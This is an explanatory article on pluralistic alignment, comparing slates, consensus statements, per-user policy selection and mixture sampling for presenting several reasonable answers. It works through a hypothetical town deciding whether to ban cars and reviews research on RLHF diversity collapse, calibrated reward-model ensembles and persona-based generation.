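# How a deployed AI model can present several reasonable answers: slates, consensus statements, per-user policies and mixture sampling

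## Background: reasonable answers, policies and four ways to deliver them

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how one AI system can serve people who disagree. Most of the work concerns language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single answer is enough when a user asks for the boiling point of water, but sensible people disagree about whether a town should ban cars from its centre. An assistant asked about the ban usually still gives one answer, and the user may never learn that there were others.

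Developers have four main options. The assistant can show several answers together, merge them into one statement that people with different views could accept, pick the answer that suits the particular user, or draw an answer at random in proportions the developers set beforehand. All four can start from the same small set of models that answer differently, but they differ greatly in what one user sees and in what a whole population of users sees.

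### A language model as a policy

A language model builds text one small piece at a time, giving every possible next piece a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Software draws an answer from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

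Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: more training, this time on examples of good answers. After that comes training on human comparisons, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, outline in three steps:

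1. People look at pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(y), so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Under the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted share of people who prefer y to y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).
3. Developers adjust the policy to earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

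A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so the scores change it less. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of the user. If 55 raters in 100 prefer one answer and 45 prefer the other, the first gets a slightly higher score, and the only effect of the 45 raters' preference is to make the gap between the scores smaller.

### Reasonable answers and three kinds of pluralism

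Most of the vocabulary for questions with several good answers comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a correct answer as one that someone can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would accept. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers. Political scientists use that term for the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time, and Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any question.

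Either ground is enough, so the window can include answers with good evidence but few supporters, as well as popular answers with thin evidence. The definitions also leave the cut-offs open, so someone has to decide how large a "significant" share is. Developers may exclude further answers for safety. One procedure Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to survey people, group similar answers, and then poll for a minimum level of support. A window that is too narrow leaves out widely held views, while one that is too wide creates false balance by including fringe views.

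They then define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply contains every reasonable answer, either as a set or combined into one text. It is steerably pluralistic with respect to a list of attributes (such as cultures, schools of philosophy or particular values) if it can produce an answer that faithfully reflects any attribute on the list. It is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does, so if 30% of the population would say yes, the model says yes 30% of the time.

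The distributional definition needs a named population, and for a general assistant it is unclear whose views should count. It also doesn't exclude harmful views. If a tenth of the population holds one, the model returns it a tenth of the time, unless developers first limit the model to reasonable answers.

### The running example: cars in a town centre

A hypothetical town is deciding whether to ban cars from its centre ("ban"), admit them only at certain hours ("hours"), or leave the centre open to them ("open"). A developer has trained three policies, each on its own reward model, and each policy has a weight.

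| Policy | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | ban | hours | open |
| B | 0.35 | hours | ban | open |
| C | 0.20 | open | hours | ban |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each policy always gives its first choice. The weights equal the shares of residents who hold each ranking, so the set is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first to the second equals the share of people who do.

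Ban has the most first choices, with 45% against 35% for hours and 20% for open. But hours wins both of its head-to-head comparisons. It beats ban by 55 to 45 with the support of the residents behind B and C, and it beats open by 80 to 20 with the support of those behind A and B. In this town, "the most popular answer" could therefore mean either the answer with the most first choices or the answer that beats each rival head-to-head.

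### Four ways to deliver the answers

A set of this kind is an ensemble: a small number of reward models, or the policies trained on them, with weights that sum to 1. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training such an ensemble in place of the usual single reward model. They then take the three kinds of pluralism from Sorensen and colleagues and turn them into instructions for a deployed system. Overton pluralism, which they rename "balanced", splits into two, so there are four forms of delivery:

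- A slate. The system sends the question to every policy and shows the answers together. A resident of the town sees ban, hours and open side by side.
- A consensus statement. The system again collects an answer from every policy, then distils them into one text, written to be acceptable to people who hold different views. In the town that text might build on limited hours, which nobody ranks last.
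- Per-user selection. For each prompt, the system picks the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared, and returns only that policy's answer. A resident who has asked for advice from a motorist's point of view might get policy C, and so "open".
- Mixture sampling. The system draws one policy at random in proportion to its weight and returns its answer. Any given resident has a 45% chance of reading "ban", a 35% chance of "hours" and a 20% chance of "open".

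The slate and the consensus statement need an answer from all three policies each time, while selection and sampling need only one. All four methods require the developer to store every policy, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues give for keeping the ensemble small.

Mixture sampling meets the distributional definition exactly here, because the residents' first choices also split 45, 35 and 20. Per-user selection is a form of steering, but a more limited one than the definition describes, because it can reflect only the viewpoints that the ensemble contains.

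### Why a single trained policy narrows

In practice, RLHF pulls most of a policy's probability onto one answer. To get varied answers, a developer therefore needs more than a single model trained on everybody's comparisons, even though that model's policy is already a probability distribution. Slocum and colleagues use a short calculation to show why RLHF concentrates probability this way.

Take just two of the town's answers, hours and ban, and let p be the share of people who prefer hours, here 0.55. In step 2 of RLHF, a perfectly fitted reward model scores hours above ban by ln(p / (1 − p)), which comes to about 0.20. In step 3, the best possible policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). If the starting policy was even between the two answers, the odds of hours against ban after training are

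(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. The original odds of 55 to 45 become about 7.4 to 1, and hours gets about 88% of the answers. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20, the odds are about 55 to 1, and hours gets about 98%, so a ten-point lead among residents becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers. Larger majorities get an even larger share. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, an 80/20 split at β = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% for the majority's answer.

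The starting policy also matters, but less as β shrinks. If it had assigned only 30% to hours and 70% to ban, hours would still end up with about 76% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05.

At β = 1 the formula would return 55%, exactly the share of residents. Developers do not set β to 1, though, because β also controls how close the policy stays to its starting point, and a model that barely changes learns little from the comparisons. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one for closeness to the starting policy and one for variety. They got their best results between the standard setting and full proportionality, because quality began to fall as variety rose.

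The calculation covers only two answers and describes an optimum that a real training run may not reach. The version for many answers assumes that preferences follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each answer has a fixed strength and wins against any set of rivals in proportion to that strength. The town's preferences don't fit this model. Under it, first choices of 45 for ban and 35 for hours would mean that ban beats hours by about 56 to 44, but hours wins because all the residents who want open roads rank it second.

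Raters can narrow the range of answers a model gives even when people don't really disagree. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to typicality bias. People like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters favour a conventional answer over an unusual one of the same quality. The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and used each answer's probability under a base model as a stand-in for how typical it was. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so clearer writing may explain some of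 this effect.

Training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias. Among equally good answers, this shifts probability towards those the base model already favoured. If α equals β, the power is 2, and two equally good answers that began at 60% and 40% finish at about 69% and 31%.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the diversity of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In one line of models, which learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the preference stage removed another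 4 points. In a second line, which learned from a wider range of sources, the losses were 38% and 23 points. (The second line began from the fine-tuned model of the first, so the comparison is not clean.) Both lines ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Narrow example answers can therefore cause most of the loss before the preference stage begins, and the formula of Slocum and colleagues explains only part of the loss.

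Not every model narrows its range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce answers more varied than the distribution they should match.

### Different models, similar answers

If one model gives too few answers, a developer might try asking several models from different companies. The best-known evidence against this is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported 25 of the models in detail. It compared answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, on a scale where 1 means that two texts' embeddings point in the same direction.

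Each model often gave similar answers to the same request. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may add little variety when its members share training data and methods.

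Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the within-model measurement on 15 newer models and got almost the same figure, an average of 0.805. But they object to the original study's baseline, which was pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Such pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2, and the study's current text acknowledges that they are not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone, which alone makes them similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 mark.

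Some of the effect remains: pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. In a direct count of metaphors, which needs no embeddings, the river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and 90.2% of the original ones. But nobody has a matched set of human answers, and people might well concentrate on the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that rewording the request reduced the share of the most common idea, so the models could still produce the rarer answers.

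Three models from three companies might all recommend limited hours to the town, so a developer who wants policies A, B and C has to check that the policies actually differ.

### Diversity within a reply and across replies

"Diversity" has two meanings here, and a system can have one without the other. Diversity within a reply is the number of distinct viewpoints one user sees at once. Diversity across replies is how much the answers to the same question differ between users or requests.

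Suppose that 100 residents ask about the cars. With a fixed slate, all 100 see the same three viewpoints, so each reply is diverse but there is no diversity across replies. With mixture sampling, each resident sees one viewpoint; about 45 read "ban", 35 "hours" and 20 "open". Any two residents have a 63.5% chance of having received different answers. A single policy trained on the choice between "hours" and "ban" does poorly on diversity both within and across replies. Each resident sees one answer, and the chance that two residents received different ones is about 21% at β = 0.1 and 3.5% at β = 0.05.

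The gap between the two levels also appears within individual models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. The researchers found the same pattern with real survey questions. When they described an imaginary respondent to the model and asked the same question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Asking once for the spread of opinion in the population instead reduced the error against the real survey from 0.46 to 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

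Other studies found similar results with newer models. *CogGym* (2026) found that, in most experiments, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for the distribution in one reply came closer to the spread of human responses than running the model ten times. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that the variation between repeated runs of GPT-5-mini was only about 12% of the variation among real people who fit the same description.

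For mixture sampling, the random draw has to happen in ordinary software outside the model, although one model may be able to write a decent slate. If a developer replaced the town's ensemble with one model told to recommend a ban 45% of the time, limited hours 35% and open roads 20%, the model probably wouldn't follow those proportions. When Jang and colleagues tried a similar split of 50, 30 and 20, the first option came back in 98% of calls. Telling the model to pick a random number first doesn't help either. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls.

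## Building a set of policies that reflects disagreement

Slates, per-user selection and mixture sampling can present only answers that some policy in the ensemble gives. If the town's developer had trained policies A and B but not C, no resident would read the case for open roads. The ensemble therefore has to reflect how people disagree, which the developer usually has to learn from raters' comparisons.

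### Pairwise calibration

A trained ensemble will rarely be pairwise calibrated exactly, so Halpern and colleagues measure how far it falls short. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, let p* be the share of people who prefer y, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward models that "vote" for y by scoring it higher. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the two shares:

error = average of (p̂ − p*)²

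The average is taken over prompts and over pairs of answers drawn from the starting policy. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if its error is at most ε, and perfectly calibrated if the error is zero.

The town's three answers form three pairs. A single reward model has to rank one answer above the other in each pair. It does best by following the majority preference every time, which gives the ranking hours, ban, open.

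| Pair | Residents who prefer the first | Best single ranking | Its squared error | Ensemble of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hours or ban | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45² = 0.2025 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 |
| hours or open | 0.80 | 1 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 |
| ban or open | 0.80 | 1 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 |

The single ranking has a mean error of about 0.094, mostly from the close contest between hours and ban. The three-member ensemble has no error.

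Only the order of the scores matters here. A reward model that scores "hours" barely above "ban" counts as a full vote for "hours", just as one with a large gap does. Halpern and colleagues chose this definition partly because it is easier to work with, and they justify it by what happens in training. At the usual small values of β, if the gap in scores is clear, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer nearly every time. When the gap is smaller or β is larger, the policy will sometimes give the other answer, so a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can produce slightly miscalibrated policies.

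### What comparisons cannot reveal

Many datasets don't record which rater made which comparison. The developer then sees only the shares, such as 55% for hours over ban, and many different populations could have produced the same shares. Here are three towns that would be indistinguishable:

| Town | Residents' rankings | First choices (ban / hours / open) |
|---|---|---|
| The town of the example | 45% ban, hours, open; 35% hours, ban, open; 20% open, hours, ban | 45 / 35 / 20 |
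| A second town | 55% hours, ban, open; 25% ban, hours, open; 20% open, ban, hours | 25 / 55 / 20 |
| A third town | 35% hours, ban, open; 25% ban, hours, open; 20% hours, open, ban; 20% ban, open, hours | 45 / 55 / 0 |

In all three, 55% prefer hours to ban, 80% prefer hours to open and 80% prefer ban to open. More comparisons of the same kind would not tell them apart, because the shares are already exact. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any ensemble that matches the shares instead of trying to recover the real groups, so a member of a calibrated ensemble may not correspond to any actual person.

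The last column of the table shows a more practical problem: pairwise comparisons do not determine which of three or more answers people would rank first. An ensemble built on the second town's rankings would be perfectly calibrated for the first town too, but mixture sampling from it would recommend limited hours to 55% of residents and a ban to 25%, although 35% and 45% actually rank those options first. With the third town's rankings, it would never recommend "open", the first choice of a fifth of the first town's residents. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Overcoming it requires richer questions, such as asking raters to rank several answers or pick the best of a larger set.

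Policies A, B and C match the residents' real rankings because the example assumes so. Anonymous comparisons alone could not have singled them out.

### How many reward models are enough

Giving every person their own reward model would achieve perfect calibration, but nobody could train or store that many. For a single prompt with m possible answers, there is always a much smaller perfectly calibrated ensemble, with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 4 for three answers and 46 for ten.

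Halpern and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every share. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of answers, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The town's developer could check all six possible rankings of three answers by hand, but ten answers have more than 3.6 million.

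A developer who accepts a small error needs far fewer members. For any ε, some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward models has an error of at most ε, and the proof works much like an opinion poll:

1. Pick k people at random and give each one a reward model that copies their preferences, all with equal weight.
2. Take a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first answer. The share among the k people will miss p by some amount, and the average squared miss is p(1 − p)/k.
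3. This is never more than 1/(4k), because p(1 − p) is largest when opinion is evenly split.
4. If random draws of k people have an average error of at most 1/(4k), at least one draw does that well or better.

Twenty-five reward models are enough for an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. Eight are enough for an error of about 0.03, or a typical miss of 18 points. As with a poll, the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. A well-chosen ensemble can do much better than the guarantee. With three members, the guaranteed error is 0.083, but the town's ensemble has no error. The proof shows only that a good ensemble exists. The developer can't build one the way the proof does, because nobody has a complete record of even one person's preferences.

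Halpern and colleagues also favor a small ensemble on principle. They worry that fitting a model to each individual would reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers, and a handful of shared policies limits both effects.

### Removing outliers

A calibrated ensemble might still contain a reward model that most people would find extreme. To detect such models, Halpern and colleagues give each reward model a disagreement score, the chance that it ranks a random pair of answers differently from a randomly chosen person. They call a reward model an outlier if its score exceeds the sum of (c + 1)√ε and c times the lowest score any reward model could achieve. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them all leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))². The developer can identify outliers without new human data by comparing each reward model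 with the rest of the ensemble.

Suppose an ensemble has an error of 0.0001 and the developer sets c to 11. Outliers then have at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.0121. The error is still small, but a reward model now counts as an outlier only if its score exceeds 0.12 plus 11 times the minimum score. Scores can't exceed 1, so the rule can identify outliers only if the best reward model differs from people's judgments less than 8% of the time. On a question that divides people more than that, the developer has to use a smaller c, which weakens the guarantee.

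The rule can also remove a policy that a minority prefers. In the town, the lowest possible disagreement score is about 0.28, for the ranking hours, ban, open. Policy C's reward model scores 0.68 because it matches the minority's preference on both pairs that involve open roads. With c = 2 and no calibration error, the cut-off is 0.57, so C is an outlier. If the developer drops C and rescales the other two weights to 0.5625 and 0.4375, the mean error rises only to about 0.03, but a fifth of the residents lose the policy that gives their preferred answer. Because the score measures distance from the majority, it cannot separate harmful views from unpopular ones, and a developer who wants to exclude harmful answers needs another test.

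### Training the ensemble step by step

Searching for all the reward models and all the weights at once would take too much computation. Halpern and colleagues instead build the ensemble one member at a time, with a standard statistical method called forward stagewise additive modelling:

1. Collect comparisons in which several people judged the same pair, and keep the split as a "soft label". If 55% preferred hours to ban, the label is 0.55.
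2. Train the first reward model so that its score gaps, converted to a number between 0 and 1, come as close as possible to the soft labels.
3. For every pair, compute the residual, which is the soft label minus the ensemble's current share.
4. Train a new reward model on the residuals, so that it concentrates on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong.
5. Add it to the ensemble, leave the earlier reward models as they are, and recalculate all the weights to minimise the squared error.
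6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the ensemble reaches a chosen size or the error on held-out data stops falling.

Step 1 departs from common practice, because most preference datasets reduce the votes on each pair to a single label for the majority's choice. In the town, majorities of 55%, 80% and 80% would all look unanimous, and ranking hours first, ban second and open third would fit the data perfectly.

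An idealised run on the town's three pairs, with each pair presented in both orders, would go like this:

| Round | New member | Weights after recalculation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hours, ban, open | 1.00 | 0.094 |
| 2 | open, ban, hours | 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 3 | ban, hours, open | 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25 | 0 |

The first member overstates the majority on every pair, so fitting the second to the residuals moves it towards the opposite ranking. No resident holds that ranking (open, ban, hours), yet adding it removes most of the error. By the third round the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, but it matches the second town in the earlier table. Deployed with mixture sampling, it would recommend limited hours too often and a ban too rarely.

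### Results on four datasets

The method needs several judgements of each pair, which few public datasets have. Halpern and colleagues found four:

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Average judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | people | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | people | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | people | 7.56 | 84% |

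The first three contain answers to general requests, and the last contains summaries of Reddit posts. On each dataset, the researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, all starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They measured calibration on prompts that were not used in training. For comparison, they calculated the lowest error possible for a single reward model that picks one answer in each pair. This corresponds to the 0.094 in the town example.

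Ensembles of two to four members already beat this bound on all four datasets, and the gains faded at around six members. The bound is demanding in one respect, because it assumes an ideal model that always identifies the majority's answer, while the ensemble's members were ordinary trained models that made mistakes.

The comparison also favours the ensemble because the bound allows a single reward model only all-or-nothing votes. The size of a single model's score gaps can also represent a split. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, one set of scores for the town's answers would predict shares of about 55%, 82% and 78%, very close to the real 55%, 80% and 80%. This restriction is fair if the aim is a varied set of policies, because a policy trained on those scores would still give "hours" far more often than its share of supporters. However, the experiment shows an advantage only over a single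 voter, not over every way of recording disagreement in one model.

The small number of judges also makes the measurements less precise. If people are evenly split and four of them judge a pair, the difference between the observed share and the true one adds 0.0625 to the average squared error, even for a perfect ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that this extra error is the same for every ensemble, so the developer can still tell which ensemble is better. With enough comparisons, an ensemble that does well on the training data will also do well on new prompts.

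### Whether the policies really differ

Calibrated reward models are useful only if the policies trained on them give different answers. Halpern and colleagues tested this by re-ranking samples, without fine-tuning or deploying any policies. They took 50 prompts, generated 100 answers to each with one fine-tuned model, and ranked the answers with each reward model. The top-ranked answer stood in for what a policy trained on that reward model would write. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than random rankings would.

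The reward models in each ensemble ranked the answers differently. They agreed most on the Reddit data, the smallest dataset and one that covers only summaries. Low agreement is limited evidence that the reward models reflect different views, because two unreliable reward models would also disagree with each other. The paper's examples are more informative. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five reward models all chose cautious answers that differed mainly in length, tone and emphasis. One answer stressed spiritual guidance, and another noted that historians have confirmed some parts. For the question of how long capitalism has to fail, one answer listed possible crises and others stressed capitalism's ability to adapt.

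Differences of this size are too small for the town's developer, who wants one policy to recommend a ban and another to recommend open roads. The test may be partly responsible, because all the candidate answers came from the same model and re-ranking cannot produce a view that none of them contained. The data may also contribute. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out in the preprint of *PAL*, a paper on learning from raters who disagree, that many preference datasets come from raters who followed strict rubrics, which removes much of the disagreement before training starts. A developer cannot learn policies A, B and C from the ratings of people who were told to reward clear and polite writing.

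### Grouping the raters

A more direct method is possible if the developer knows which rater made each comparison. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), sorts raters into a fixed number of clusters. It starts with one reward model per cluster, then alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and retraining each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned raters. In an experiment with 60 simulated raters from two groups, every rater was in the right cluster after four rounds. The reward models could serve as an ensemble, each weighted by its cluster's share of the raters.

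The same paper measured how accurately a single reward model predicts the choices of a majority and a minority. When the two simulated groups were equal in size, accuracy was roughly 70% for each. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues train a single "max-min" policy, rather than a set of policies, to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In one test with a ten-to-one majority, a policy trained on a single reward model beat the starting model in only 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while the max-min policy did so in 60%, with no loss to the majority. In the town, suppose a resident gets 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. A ban and open roads each leave some group with 1 point, but limited hours gives every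 group at least 2, so a max-min policy would recommend limited hours. That may be the fairest single answer, but it would still be the only answer residents see.

Hard clustering puts each person in exactly one group. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each person as a weighted blend of a few prototypes. A resident might be 70% like the typical supporter of limited hours and 30% like the typical motorist. Each prototype is a point in a space of possible answers, and people prefer the answers closest to their own blend. In a second version, the points also depend on the prompt. The prototypes come from everyone's pooled data, so a new user has to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their blend. With ten comparisons from each new user, the method predicted new users' choices with 92% accuracy, compared with 93% for users in the training data. A rival personalised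 method reached 55% on new users. The test was easy because the preferences were artificial, with one group always choosing the longer summary and the other the shorter.

Knowing who made which comparison provides information that the shares lack. In the example town, the residents who prefer open roads to a ban also prefer limited hours to a ban, while in the second town the residents who prefer open roads to a ban prefer the ban to limited hours. Asking the same people both questions would tell the two towns apart. But the developer then has to assume that a person who belongs to a group on one topic belongs to it on the next. Halpern and colleagues doubt this, arguing that preferences depend heavily on context and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Small groups may also provide too little data to train on. This seems a good reason not to rely on broad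 demographic groups, but it is a weaker one when the developer groups people by their answers on the topic itself.

Some methods avoid both clusters and ensembles. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that give each answer an average score and a variance, which is high when the answer is controversial. For the town, this could show that opinion on the ban is split, but it would not supply separate policies to deploy. Other methods start from models that represent particular communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a system that weights such models by each community's share of the population, for example the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Those weights work only as well as party predicts opinion on the question asked. The paper's own method trains on survey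 data that gives the spread of values for every question.

### Portfolios of policies

People can also disagree about how to weigh one group's interests against another's. One official might want the highest average benefit, and another might care most about whoever is worst off. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) build a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for each of these principles.

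The generalised p-means are a family of formulas that represent different principles for combining everyone's benefits into one number. At p = 1 the number is the ordinary average. As p falls, people with low benefits count for more, until at p = −∞ only the worst-off person counts. One algorithm builds a set of policies by starting at a very low value of p and training the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher value up to which this policy still achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible result, trains a new policy there, and continues until it reaches p = 1. The number of policies grows with ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest possible reward. Requiring results closer to the optimum therefore takes more policies.

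The portfolios in the experiments never needed more than ten policies. In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, four policies achieved at least 99.8% of the best result for every p the researchers checked, compared with 61% for four policies picked at random. The other tests involved phone calls to participants in a maternal health programme in India and a taxi dividing its time between four routes. None involved language models, but *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) has since extended the idea to them, with guarantees on the size and quality of the portfolio. Its policies cover different weightings of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. It is easier for that user to choose by comparing a few finished policies.

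A portfolio doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement about the answers, however. With the points used above, limited hours has both the highest average in the town (2.35, against 2.25 for a ban and 1.40 for open roads) and the highest minimum. A near-optimal portfolio could therefore consist of policy B alone. Portfolios also have no weights that correspond to shares of the population, so mixture sampling would need weights from somewhere else. They suit a decision-maker who has to choose one policy and wants to see the trade-offs first. (Developers can also blend several policies into one, as Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) do in *MPO*.)

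### One model with several personas

The easiest way for a developer to build the set is to give one model a different persona for each viewpoint, such as a shopkeeper, a cyclist or a commuter who drives. This requires no training. In *More Is Not More* (2026), the shortest persona instructions name only a role, such as an elementary school teacher. Longer ones add a name, age, race and city, then income, religion and political leaning, and finally a 150-word life story.

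Halpern and colleagues object that models with personas are often inconsistent or stereotyped and miss the finer differences between groups, although they did not test their own ensembles against personas. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people in a large American survey, but 60–69% among respondents simulated by language models. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people and as much as 67% among respondents simulated by one model. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) cites earlier studies in which personas lowered performance for some identities or made a model's output more toxic.

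In the town, a motorist persona would probably argue for open roads every time, while some real motorists would accept limited hours or even want a ban. This matters most for mixture sampling, where a developer might set the weight of "open" to the share of residents who drive and so greatly overstate its support. Stereotyping may do less harm in a slate, where clearly different arguments matter more than accurate proportions. Even there, a developer should label the answers by position, because a label such as "the motorist's view" would attribute to all motorists an opinion that many of them don't hold.

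## Showing several answers at once

Software can produce a slate in five steps:

1. Generate more candidate answers than the user will see.
2. Remove the unreasonable ones.
3. Merge candidates that say the same thing in different words.
4. Choose a few of the remaining answers.
5. Order them, label them and show them.

Steps 2 to 5 cannot restore a view that step 1 missed, so much of the research is about generating candidates that really differ.

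### Generating candidates

The simplest method is to ask one model the same question several times, but this works badly once training has narrowed the range of answers the model gives. In the town example, a policy trained with β = 0.1 on the choice between "hours" and "ban" recommends limited hours 88% of the time. Five samples from it all recommend limited hours about 53% of the time (0.88⁵), and the developer would need 24 samples for a 95% chance of seeing "ban" at least once. At β = 0.05, five samples all agree about 90% of the time.

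Developers can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely pieces of text more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found two reasons why this doesn't help much. At each step of writing, a few acceptable continuations get most of the probability, and the rest goes to a long tail that mixes acceptable continuations with nonsense, so a higher temperature produces more of both. The ranking within the tail is also unreliable, so no cut-off separates the good continuations from the bad. The losses from a cut-off multiply over the length of an answer. If a cut-off strict enough to prevent nonsense discards a tenth of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the acceptable answers remain possible.

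Asking for several answers in a single reply usually works better, because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Verbalized sampling is a variant in which the model also gives a probability for each answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this on everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all favoured secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over economic and physical security. Their answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

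The researchers then sampled sets of four candidate answers separately, and only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, while 30% included one that emphasised security. When they asked a model for four responses with diverse values in one prompt, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name any of those values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures come from an automated judge that agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

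The choice of candidates also affects training, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. In the same study, models learned all four kinds of values much better from one model's deliberately varied answers than from answers sampled separately from 21 models. The researchers varied answers in this way to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 answer sets in the dataset, so it could supply the repeated judgements needed to train a calibrated ensemble.

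Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that asking instruction-tuned models for a list made their stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories. Long lists also tend to become repetitive.

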